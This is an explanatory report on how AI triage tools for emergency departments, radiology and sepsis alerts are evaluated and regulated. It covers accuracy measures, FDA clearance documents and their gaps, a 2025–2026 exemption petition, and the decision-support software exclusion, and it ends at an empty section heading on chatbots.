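# What pre-deployment documentation misses about AI triage performance in real clinical settings

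## What AI triage tools do and how their accuracy is measured

AI triage tools are software that ranks, flags or sorts patients or their scans by urgency, so that the most urgent cases get attention first. In emergency departments, a nurse usually does this sorting when patients arrive, using a scale such as the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, put emergency visits in the United States at more than 145 million a year, far more than departments can comfortably handle. Radiologists also need to sort cases, because a scan that shows bleeding in the brain sits in the same reading queue as a routine follow-up.

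Hospitals usually adopt these tools based on pre-deployment documentation, such as a regulator's clearance summary, the product's labelling or a vendor's performance brief. (Clearance is US permission to market a device that its maker has shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale.) These documents often report high accuracy. Whether that means a tool is safe to roll out depends on who has to act on its output and on what the accuracy figures measure.

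### Who acts on the output

Triage notification software, a US device class, alerts clinicians to urgent scans, and radiologists act on the alerts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such product in 2018, for stroke, according to *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) count more than 87 since then in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes typical uses, which are head CT, chest X-rays, stroke imaging and CT scans for clots in the lungs.

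The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines triage software narrowly. The software notifies a designated list of clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is available. It does not mark a location on the image or remove any case from the reading queue, and standard care remains the default for every scan. Under the definition in the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database, clinicians receive only triage and notification from the image analysis, so a radiologist has to read the scan to find out why it may be urgent.

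The form of the notification has a large effect on reporting time. In a review of 38 studies, summarised in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Momin and colleagues found that software that reordered the radiologist's worklist cut reporting time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for passive notification widgets.

Hospital nurses and doctors act on early-warning scores, which track patients already in the hospital's care. Many of these scores target sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection, because earlier treatment works better. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024) cites estimates of over 48.9 million sepsis cases and about 11 million deaths a year worldwide. A sepsis score recalculates each patient's risk as new measurements enter the electronic record. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence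 in Sepsis Management* reports that Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch updated its scores every hour. In a six-month pilot in the emergency department, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis.

Emergency nurses use acuity tools, which suggest a triage level when a patient arrives. Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the diagnostics company Danaher, studied one at three emergency departments. The tool uses age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems to predict how likely the patient is to need critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It suggests level 1 or 2, the most urgent, if the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough, and otherwise uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The suggestion appears within seconds, with its reasons in plain language, and the nurse may overrule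 it. After the departments introduced the tool, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. This large shift is an improvement only if it involved little undertriage, which means giving an urgent case too low a priority.

**Members of the public** act on advice from symptom checkers and chatbots, usually without a clinician reviewing it first. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in February 2026, evaluated OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 clinician-written cases, each under 16 conditions. The product undertriaged 52% of the true emergencies. For example, it recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, though it handled stroke and anaphylaxis correctly.

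Other studies report much lower undertriage rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, covers only respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 4.7% of all responses and 8% of high-risk ones, and Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3% and 22%. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* gives a range across studies from 2% to about 17%, though the lowest figure may partly reflect a stricter definition that counted only undertriage likely to cause harm. These rates come from different products and different cases, and some are percentages of all patients while others are percentages of emergencies alone, so a hospital can learn little from an undertriage rate without knowing its denominator.

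### One alert from data to action

Boussina and colleagues describe a sepsis alert from end to end. Their model, COMPOSER, runs in two emergency departments at UC San Diego.

Once an hour, software pulls each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications from the record. The model uses these data to calculate a score for the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from its training cases, it returns "indeterminate" instead. The team set the alert threshold, the score above which the tool raises an alert, so that the model would catch 80% of sepsis cases.

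A score above the threshold triggers a pop-up listing the main reasons for the score, but only when a nurse opens that patient's chart. The team chose nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and miss the alert. The software doesn't show the alert for patients who have left, who receive comfort care only, or who have already started the hospital's standard sepsis treatment.

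The nurse can reply that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests are under way, or that they will notify the physician immediately. Any reply silences the alert for 8 or 12 hours. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify the physician for roughly 55% of alerts and closed about 5.9% without replying.

Nothing changes for the patient until a physician examines them and orders antibiotics or fluids. Accuracy figures also leave out delays in this process. A patient who worsens just after an hourly update has to wait for the next one, and then for someone to open the chart. Scan triage follows the same sequence, with an image instead of the record and a radiologist's worklist instead of the chart.

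### The accuracy measures, with one example

Suppose 1,000 patients visit a department, 30 of them are urgent, and the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| No alert | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the tool flags, here 24 of 30 (80%). Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unflagged, here 873 of 970 (90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly urgent, here 24 of 121 (about 20%), so about four in five alerts are false despite the high sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is misleading here because the tool scores 89.7%, while one that never raised an alert would score 97%.

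The low PPV comes from prevalence, the share of patients who are urgent in the first place:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the example's numbers, this is 0.024 ÷ 0.121, or about 20%. Ten per cent of the non-urgent patients is far more people than 80% of the urgent ones, because the non-urgent group is much larger.

The same arithmetic applies to products on the market. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) studied BriefCase, Aidoc's software for flagging suspected clots in the lungs. BriefCase's clearance summary gives a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 89.9%. If those figures held at the University of Chicago, where 15% of the relevant scans showed a clot, the PPV would be about 61%. At a site where 3% did, the same figures would give a PPV of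 about 22%.

Prevalence also depends on which images are counted. Clots appeared in 15% of the scans the software was built to analyse, but in only 0.3% of everything the same radiologists had to read.

**The alert threshold** determines the balance between missed cases and false alarms. If the department in the example lowers its threshold so that sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 80%, the tool catches 27 urgent patients instead of 24, but staff handle 194 false alerts instead of 97. The right setting depends on how much harm a missed case causes and how much checking the staff can do. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) projected this trade-off for emergency departments under assumed prevalences and thresholds, estimating 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations per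 10,000 visits.

A triage tool saves no time if it flags every scan or none, because the scans stay in their original order either way. Thompson and colleagues found this for patients with clots when they simulated the whole range of thresholds for BriefCase.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the tool scores a random urgent case above a random non-urgent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers like it because it lets them compare models before anyone has picked a threshold. Ashour and colleagues pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and got 0.874. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports values from 0.642 to 0.991 across 14 retrospective studies.

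AUROC does not measure alert burden, the number of alerts staff must handle for each true case or each shift. COMPOSER had a very good AUROC of 0.938 to 0.945 in emergency departments. At the threshold that catches 80% of sepsis cases, its PPV was 20.1%, or about five alerts for each true case, which is almost exactly the figure in the example above.

A tool can also use its score to leave uncertain cases undecided. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category, for use in symptom-checking apps. The best reached an AUROC of 0.87 for recognising emergencies from a user's first few answers. With a 5% error margin, it could rule an emergency in or out for about half of users, and the rest would need the longer questionnaire.

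**Calibration** is the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool gives 200 patients a 10% risk of being urgent, about 20 of them turn out to be urgent. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the tool ranks patients. If a fault halved every predicted risk, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but many urgent patients would drop below a fixed threshold and trigger no alert. Acuity tools that convert probabilities into levels 1 to 5 are vulnerable to this problem. Mohamed and colleagues found calibration results in only 3 of the 14 studies they examined.

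All of these measures also depend on a rule for who counts as urgent, so two tools with the same sensitivity may be detecting quite different things. Thompson and colleagues used the final diagnosis of a senior radiologist. Boussina and colleagues required signs of organ dysfunction plus a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so a patient counts as septic partly because doctors treated them as septic. Levin's tool predicts admission and critical care, which depend on the hospital's usual practice and available beds as well as the patient's illness.

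### From good documents to safe rollout: six premises

The inference from "the documents are in order" to "it is safe to roll out" needs all of the following to be true.

1. **The documents show the accuracy they state.** The test must have used suitable cases, a sensible definition of urgency and enough patients. BriefCase's 90.6% sensitivity, for instance, has a 95% confidence interval from 82.2% to 95.9%, so the evidence is compatible with a tool that misses one clot in six.
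2. **That accuracy holds at this site.** Patients, scanners and record-keeping differ between hospitals. The check is external validation, which means testing a finished tool on patients from a place or time that its developers did not use to build it. Mohamed and colleagues found it in 5 of 14 studies.
3. **The measure reflects the alerts staff will see, early enough to help.** A high AUROC is compatible with four false alerts in five. A sepsis alert that appears after the doctor has ordered antibiotics may still count as a correct prediction.
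4. **Staff respond.** Someone has to see the alert, believe it and have time to act, and response tends to decline as uninformative alerts pile up (alert fatigue).
5. **Their response improves care.** Faster reading helps only if treatment follows sooner. The patients whom the tool did not flag count too: in simulations of brain imaging, Mastrianni and colleagues found that moving flagged scans forward can substantially delay other urgent conditions that no tool targets. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* therefore includes the effect on non-flagged cases among the things to measure.
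6. **All this stays true.** Patients, practice and software change after release, and performance can drift. The UC San Diego team rechecks COMPOSER's sensitivity and PPV every two weeks for this reason.

The inference depends on all six premises, so if any one fails, the documents alone no longer support the rollout. For example, even a very accurate sepsis model doesn't help patients if nurses ignore its alerts. A failed premise doesn't prove that the tool does harm, and a hospital might have other grounds for using it, such as a trial on its own wards.

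A hospital that is 90% confident in each of the six premises should be only about 53% confident in all six if its doubts are independent. The doubts are probably linked, since staff tend to pay less attention to a tool that performs badly at their site, so the combined figure could well be higher, though still well below 90%.

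## What clearance documents contain and which failures they catch

US law requires a regulator to check only the first of the six premises. Before a maker can sell triage notification software in the United States, the FDA examines evidence that the software is as accurate as the maker claims. This review can catch many problems, but hospitals see only a small part of it.

### How 510(k) clearance works

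US law puts medical devices into three classes, described in a Federal Register notice (2025). For class I, the general rules that apply to all devices are enough. Class II covers devices for which those rules are not enough, but regulators know enough to write special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. Class III covers devices that support life or may pose an unreasonable risk, and for which regulators know too little to rely on general rules or special controls. These need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Triage notification software is in class II.

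The maker of such a device normally has to notify the FDA under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It cannot sell the device until the agency finds it "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a legally marketed device that did not need premarket approval. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, they must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

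Clearance compares a new device with an older one, so its value depends on how good the older device was. The FDA does not always require new clinical evidence, so small differences can add up along a chain of devices that each rely on the one before. Roughly a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices without AI.

The chain of predicates for triage software begins with Viz.ai's ContaCT, a 2018 stroke product that looks for blocked large arteries in CT angiograms of the brain (scans taken after an injection of contrast dye). ContaCT had no predicate, so Viz.ai used the De Novo route for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk devices, and the FDA set the special controls for the whole class. Innolitics' *ContaCT* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, in which the reviewers match Viz.ai's evidence to those controls.

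### The special controls, one at a time

The regulation, which FindLaw prints in full, has five requirements for design and testing and six for labelling.

First, the maker must describe the algorithm in detail, including its inputs, main components, effect on clinical practice and limitations. The description can reveal blind spots that follow from the design. ContaCT traces the large vessels, measures how far the dye extends along them and sends a notification if the length is under 60 mm. Before that, it screens out scans that are incomplete, of poor quality or affected by metal in the brain, such as an aneurysm clip. A stroke doctor can infer that a patient with a clip may never trigger a notification, however accurate the software is on other patients. A reader can infer much less about a neural network that goes straight from image to score, because its blind spots depend mostly on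 its training examples.

The maker must also specify its test protocols and datasets in advance. Otherwise it could try several alert thresholds, or several definitions of an urgent scan, and report whichever gave the best figures. In practice, only the FDA can check for this, because doing so requires the original protocol.

The third control requires results that show "effective triage" and a test set with enough cases from each important subgroup to estimate performance for that subgroup, with a confidence interval. The subgroups include associated diseases and the way the images were acquired, so this control should reveal an untested scanner type.

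The protection weakens as the subgroups get smaller. If a test includes 140 positive scans, split evenly among four makes of scanner, and the software finds 33 of the 35 from one make, its sensitivity for that make is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 98%. Such a test would expose software that fails outright on one make of scanner, but it could easily miss a ten-percentage-point drop in sensitivity.

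The fourth control, stand-alone testing, reveals a weak algorithm by having the software analyse stored scans with known answers, without a clinician. Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 angiograms from two US sites, half of them showing a blocked artery. Sensitivity was 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and specificity was 89.6% (83.7% to 93.9%).

Stand-alone testing is the main form of evaluation for triage devices, according to *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's book *From X-Rays to AI*. Software that detects or diagnoses disease often also needs a study in which radiologists read the same cases with and without its help. The book gives the example of Chest-CAD, whose maker tested 24 readers on 238 cases. Triage software usually reaches the market without such a study, so its clearance documents contain little or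 no evidence about how clinicians respond to its alerts.

The evidence on speed varies too. The regulation's example of effective triage is a shorter time until clinicians review the prioritised images. Viz.ai came fairly close to measuring that. In 44 cases that ContaCT correctly flagged, the average time from scan to notification of a specialist was 7.3 minutes, against 58.7 minutes under usual care, although the specialist still has to open the images. For two later chest X-ray products, RAPS lists only the software's own time to notification, which is 13.1 seconds for one and 30 seconds for the other. These processing times don't show whether a radiologist looked at the scan any sooner.

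The fifth control covers software documentation. The main part is a hazard analysis, which lists each hazard, its severity, likelihood and causes, and what the maker has done about it. Viz.ai wrote separate analyses for its backend, cloud service and mobile app. The maker must also trace each software requirement to a part of the design and to a test, which reveals any requirement that nobody tested. Of all the controls, this one is the most likely to find a software fault, such as an alert attached to the wrong patient.

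Clearance documents cover less of the hospital's own set-up. ContaCT's forwarding software selects scans by the labels in their image files, using settings that each hospital configures. If a radiology department renamed its stroke protocol, scans might stop reaching the server, and no test by the maker would have revealed the problem.

The labelling must cover:

- the patients for whom the device is indicated
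- its intended users and their training
- situations in which it may fail or perform below expectations
- compatible scanners and imaging protocols
- operating instructions
- a detailed summary of the tests, with confidence intervals and subgroup results.

Clearance documents can reveal a mismatch between a tool and a site, but only if someone at the site checks its patients and equipment against them. For example, a tool indicated for adults has no documented accuracy on a children's ward or with a scanner missing from its compatibility list.

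The ContaCT decision also considers the potential for harm in each of four possible results. A correct alert brings the specialist in earlier. If the software misses a blockage, it sends no notification and the radiologist finds the blockage in the usual way. A false alert takes a little of the specialist's time, which the FDA's summary concludes does not affect the patient. If there is no blockage and the software sends no alert, nothing changes. By this reasoning, the software can help patients and has little potential to harm them.

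The argument is reasonable for a single scan, but it assumes that usual care stays as good once the software is running. If radiologists start to read unflagged scans later or less carefully, a blockage the software misses no longer gets the same care. The argument also assumes that false alerts are a small burden, but they add up for a specialist who receives all of them. Stand-alone testing cannot check either assumption because it involves no radiologists and no reading queue.

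### What the FDA sees and what the public sees

Most of the evidence behind a clearance stays confidential. The American College of Radiology (2026) describes 510(k) summaries as the public's primary source on a device's background, performance and limitations, and uses them to build its own catalogue of radiology AI. The full submission also contains the validation methods, risk-management material and other technical files.

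The published ContaCT decision replaces the workflow diagram with the marking "(b) (4)", the code in US freedom-of-information law for trade secrets and confidential business information. The section on hazards lists the headings of Viz.ai's analysis and records that the FDA found the content sufficient. It does not name the hazards, so a hospital cannot learn from it which ones Viz.ai considered.

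Researchers have reviewed the public summaries of all 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared from September 1995 to July 2023 and documented in some detail how much the summaries leave out.

| Missing from the public summary | Devices | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 368 | 53.3% |
| Whether data collection was retrospective or prospective | 386 | 55.9% |
| Sensitivity | 525 | 76.0% |
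| Number of sites | 564 | 81.6% |
| PPV | 648 | 93.8% |
| Patient demographics | 660 | 95.5% |

Only six devices had evidence from a randomised trial, or 1.6% of the 368 devices with a stated study design and 0.9% of all 691. Three summaries included patient outcomes. The median sample size was 300 and the median number of sites was four, among the summaries that reported each figure.

These figures cover only public documents, so a maker whose summary gives no study design may still have done a study, and the FDA may well have read it. The 691 devices also include whole scanners and laboratory equipment, for which sensitivity may not be a sensible measure. Triage software is probably better documented than the average device, since its special controls call for accuracy results. The missing demographics are harder to explain, because patients' age, sex and ethnicity matter for most of these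 devices.

Whether the information is confidential or never existed makes little practical difference to a hospital that is buying triage software and wants to know if the test patients resembled its own. The hospital can ask the vendor for the full labelling before it signs a contract, because the special controls require the labelling to include dataset characteristics and subgroup results.

Reports of harm after release do not fill the gap. The FDA's databases held 489 adverse events for 36 of the 691 devices (5.2%), made up of 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, and makers had recalled 40 devices. The other 655 devices had no reported events, either because they are very safe or because people rarely report problems with them. The second explanation is quite plausible for triage software, because an urgent scan that the software fails to flag waits in the queue like any other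 and is harder to notice than a scanner that will not start. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) warned the FDA that failures of radiology AI "may be silent" and may take the form of missed findings or inappropriate triage.

### One filing worked through: BriefCase for pneumothorax

Aidoc uses the name BriefCase for several products. Thompson and colleagues studied one that flags clots in the lungs. Innolitics' *BriefCase* covers another, cleared separately in March 2022 (K214043), that flags suspected pneumothorax on adult chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung.

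RAPS reports the results of Aidoc's test on 619 X-rays, of which 139 showed a pneumothorax and 480 did not. Sensitivity was 94.2% (95% confidence interval 89.9% to 97.8%), specificity was 90.8% (88.1% to 93.1%) and the AUROC was 0.969. The software found 131 of the 139 cases and raised 44 false alerts. Since 131 of its 175 alerts were correct, the PPV in the test set was about 75%.

In the test set, 22% of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax. The proportion is probably much lower in ordinary hospital work, which would lower the PPV. The rates below the first row are assumptions.

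| X-rays with a pneumothorax | PPV | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (test set) | 75% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 53% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 35% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 9% | 10.7 |

At 1% prevalence, a hospital that takes 10,000 chest X-rays has 100 patients with a pneumothorax. The software finds 94 of them and raises about 910 false alerts.

Aidoc had a good reason to use so many positive cases. If 1% of X-rays were positive, it would have needed about 13,900 consecutive X-rays to collect 139 positives. Other makers also use many positives. Annalise's pneumothorax software, which Innolitics also lists, was tested on 949 X-rays, of which 413 were positive, and half of the ContaCT scans were positive. A test set with many positives gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity, which a reviewer needs to judge the algorithm, but it is a poor guide to how many alerts staff will see.

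The PPV depends much more on the rate of pneumothorax than on the uncertainty in the test results. At a 1% rate, the PPV would be about 7% if sensitivity and specificity were both at the low ends of their confidence intervals, and about 13% if both were at the high ends. Increasing the rate from 1% to 5% raises the PPV from 9% to 35%. A hospital that wants to predict its alert burden would therefore learn more by counting its own pneumothorax cases than from a larger vendor test.

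The clearance figures can still be accurate, and a hospital that knows its own rate of positives can use them to predict this problem. The software may also be worth having with a PPV of 9%, because a false alert takes a radiologist one look at an X-ray, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. Problems are more likely if managers expect three in four alerts to be right and have planned staffing on that basis.

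### Whether monitoring could replace review

Premarket review is slow and expensive, and some companies would like to move part of the checking to after release. On 15 January 2021, the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed in a notice to end 510(k) review for 83 types of class II device, and the plan covered AI software. The next administration withdrew the proposal in April, saying the department had published it "without adequate scientific support", according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

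In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai, through the consultancy Rubrum Advising, petitioned the FDA for a narrower exemption covering triage software and three types of software that detect or diagnose disease on images. The exemption would have let a maker with one triage clearance release further triage products without a new 510(k). A triage clearance would not have counted towards an exemption for detection or diagnosis software, a limit that Carey quotes in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

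Under Harrison.ai's proposal, makers would still have had to meet the special controls and the rules on quality systems, recalls and adverse event reports. They would also have had to monitor performance after release, make results exportable and supply the software only to sites with a training programme. But the FDA would not have examined the test evidence before the product went on sale.

The company mainly argued that the present system keeps useful software from American patients. Its petition, quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from premarket*, calls US regulation "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI". Makers respond by seeking clearance for a few findings at a time. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company contrasts this with tools in Sydney, London and Hong Kong that check a chest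 X-ray for more than 100 findings. It also cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

Two other vendors, Lunit and Quibim, supported the petition. Lunit argued that requiring experienced makers to file a new 510(k) for every minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety and delays access. Quibim made its support conditional on transparency and user training. The point about narrow clearances has some merit, since a radiologist reads the whole X-ray and does not look for one disease at a time.

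RSNA opposed the exemption. It argued that accuracy depends on the training data, the patients, the type of scan and the workflow, so one product's success is poor evidence that the next will work. It also considered post-release monitoring systems for AI too undeveloped to replace review. The Coalition for Health AI, the Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging and RevealDx, a vendor, also opposed the exemption.

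The American College of Radiology took a more conditional position and listed the changes it wanted if the FDA granted the petition. Its members worried that responsibility for safety would shift to hospitals with no payment for the extra work. The college also pointed out that exempted devices would have no 510(k) summaries, which are incomplete but are hospitals' main public source of information on the devices. It therefore asked for a public "model card" to replace them.

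Under the statute, a petition counts as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days. The agency refused the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the agency objected on both legal and public-interest grounds. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, by Carey, gives the fullest account of the agency's reasoning.

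The FDA first objected that a clearance applies to a device and does not certify its maker. It may not even show that the maker has experience with the processes behind the device, since a company can hold a clearance for a device it did not develop. Work on one disease may transfer poorly to another, because each needs its own clinical expertise, data collection and reference standard. The agency also objected to the monitoring plans, because makers would have judged the risk of their own devices and decided what monitoring was proportionate, and the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate individual plans.

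According to Carey, the FDA supported the first objection by looking at all the 510(k)s it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put every one of them on hold, which stops the review until the maker answers the agency's questions. The reasons for each hold included deficiencies in the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the makers already had a similar authorised product.

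Harrison.ai's version differs slightly, referring to all submissions filed under the code and to testing deficiencies "in most cases". If Carey's wording is right, the figure leaves out any maker that gave up or was refused. Neither account names the product code, so the statistic may not concern triage software.

The FDA took this statistic as evidence that experienced makers still submit inadequate tests. Harrison.ai replied that if every submission runs into trouble, the evidence requirements deserve a closer look. The statistic alone cannot show who is right. The FDA's questions to makers are confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a typical deficiency was a missing scanner type or a disagreement about statistics. The statistic still weakens the case for the petition's central condition. If makers with an earlier clearance ran into the same trouble as everyone else, an earlier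 clearance is a weak sign that the next product's tests will be sound.

The other main disagreement was about whether users would notice a problem. The FDA may exempt a class II device if users can readily detect changes that affect safety before those changes cause harm, and the petition argued that radiologists could do so by looking at the images. The agency replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown when the software gives its output. After a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to tell a true positive from a false one.

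This reply is weaker for triage software than for diagnostic software, because a radiologist reads every scan that triage software analyses, usually within hours or days, so a hospital can compare the alerts with the final reports and count the misses. The FDA's suggested alternative, a predetermined change control plan, lets a maker agree future software updates with the agency in advance instead of filing again for each one. It does not involve this kind of check by hospitals. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said that such plans do not change the evidence requirements for new multi-finding tools.

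Even for triage software, monitoring would be a slow substitute for review. At the assumed rate of 1%, a hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day has about one pneumothorax case a day, so it needs five weeks to collect 35. As in the scanner example, 35 cases leave a confidence interval about 17 points wide. A moderately weak product could therefore stay in use for months before the hospital had good evidence against it. Aidoc's test set had 139 positive cases before any patient depended on the result. Many hospitals would not count their cases at all, and the American College of Radiology expects that most practices, especially small ones, would have to rely on the maker's assurances.

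## Triage software that reaches patients without clearance

Much triage software never goes through the review that ContaCT and BriefCase did. Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on some of the rest, and makers of general chatbots describe them as non-medical products. A hospital that buys such a tool, or a patient who opens one on a phone, usually has only the maker's account of its accuracy.

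### The four-part exclusion

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes clinical decision support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern from a sensor such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
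3. It gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and leaves the judgment to them.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Scan triage software fails criterion 1 because it analyses images. Sepsis scores and emergency acuity tools mostly work from the health record, so their status usually depends on criteria 3 and 4. The FDA revised its interpretation of both criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

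The FDA now treats software that gives a single answer more leniently. Its 2022 guidance required software to offer a list of options to meet criterion 3, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A single answer still fails the criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a score that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how a developer should judge that only one option is appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that the FDA can withdraw this leniency at any time because it has not changed its interpretation of the statute.

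The change for time-critical software has caused more confusion. In 2022 the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed criterion 3, but it now considers time-criticality under criterion 4. The National Law Review emphasised that the agency had removed most of the language that made such software fail criterion 3 automatically. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the analysis as now spread across both criteria. Covington, Gonzalez and Newberger all concluded that little had changed in practice. The consultancy Hardian Health warned in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that many readers had mistaken the edit for a relaxation.

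The guidance supports the view that little has changed. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Failing one criterion is enough to make the software a device. The FDA's leniency toward software that gives a single answer doesn't apply, because it covers only software that meets the other three criteria.

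The FDA's examples probably caused some of the confusion. Several describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4" without separating the reasons for each. At a public briefing that March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff explained that time pressure now counts only under criterion 4.

Two kinds of software that the guidance classifies as devices are very close to the early-warning scores hospitals use. One analyses patient information to detect sepsis or stroke and alerts a clinician. The other checks hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration.

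The boundary is less clear for software without an alarm. FDA staff said at the briefing that an acute-care setting does not by itself make software a device, and that not every prediction about the next 24 hours fails criterion 4. A maker might therefore change the legal status of a ward risk score without changing the model, by changing its stated purpose from prompting an immediate response to informing a daily review. Busy nurses might use the score the same way under either purpose.

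Emergency acuity tools, such as the one Levin and colleagues studied, do not appear among the FDA's examples. The closest example is software that chooses a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury, which the FDA counts as a device because the patient may need immediate treatment. A maker could argue that its tool gives reasons in plain language that a nurse can read in a few seconds. That argument looks weak because checking a reason takes much longer than reading it.

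No one has to settle these questions before a product goes on sale. The guidance is not binding, and a maker that believes its software is excluded can sell it, although the FDA offers voluntary procedures for asking first. A missing clearance may therefore mean that the software is legally excluded, that the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules, or that the maker has misread them. A hospital can ask the vendor which of these applies and, if the vendor relies on the exclusion, how the software meets each criterion.

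The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, provided it to hundreds of US hospitals without FDA clearance, and researchers later found it much less accurate than Epic's figures suggested. This finding is evidence about vendor documentation but does not directly show anything about clearance, because the FDA had not reviewed those figures.

### The documents that come with uncleared tools

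The FDA recommends that makers of excluded software document it in some detail, so that clinicians can review its recommendations. The FDA asks for:

- the intended users and patients
- the inputs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm
- enough about the data for a clinician to judge whether it represents their own patients
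- the results of validation studies, including groups in which the software is untested or unreliable
- a warning in the output when a patient's data are missing or unexpected.

This information can affect whether the FDA treats software as a device. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, software reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report and lists follow-up options. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and its use is not urgent. The FDA would still treat it as a device, partly because clinicians could not tell whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.

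The list includes more than many makers of cleared devices disclose in public. Over 95% of the 691 public summaries described in the previous section lacked patient demographics. But the list is only a recommendation, and makers may choose another way to make their software reviewable. The FDA has at least read the evidence behind a clearance, while no regulator checks an excluded tool's documents before a hospital relies on them.

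A second set of documents comes from a US rule on health-record software, HTI-1, which the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024. From 1 January 2025, it required developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 standard facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool they supply with that software. These include the tool's purpose, training data, performance, any external validation and the plan for updates.

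HTI-1 covers sepsis scores whether or not they are devices, including the kind of product that the FDA had not reviewed. It requires disclosure but sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer that has done no external validation can comply by stating that the information is not available. A buyer can treat that answer as a reason to test the tool locally.

In December 2025 the department proposed another rule, HTI-5, which would remove these "model card" disclosure requirements with the stated aim of reducing the burden on developers. A hospital that wants the information would be safer requiring it in the contract than relying on the regulation.

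### Chatbots and their stated purpose

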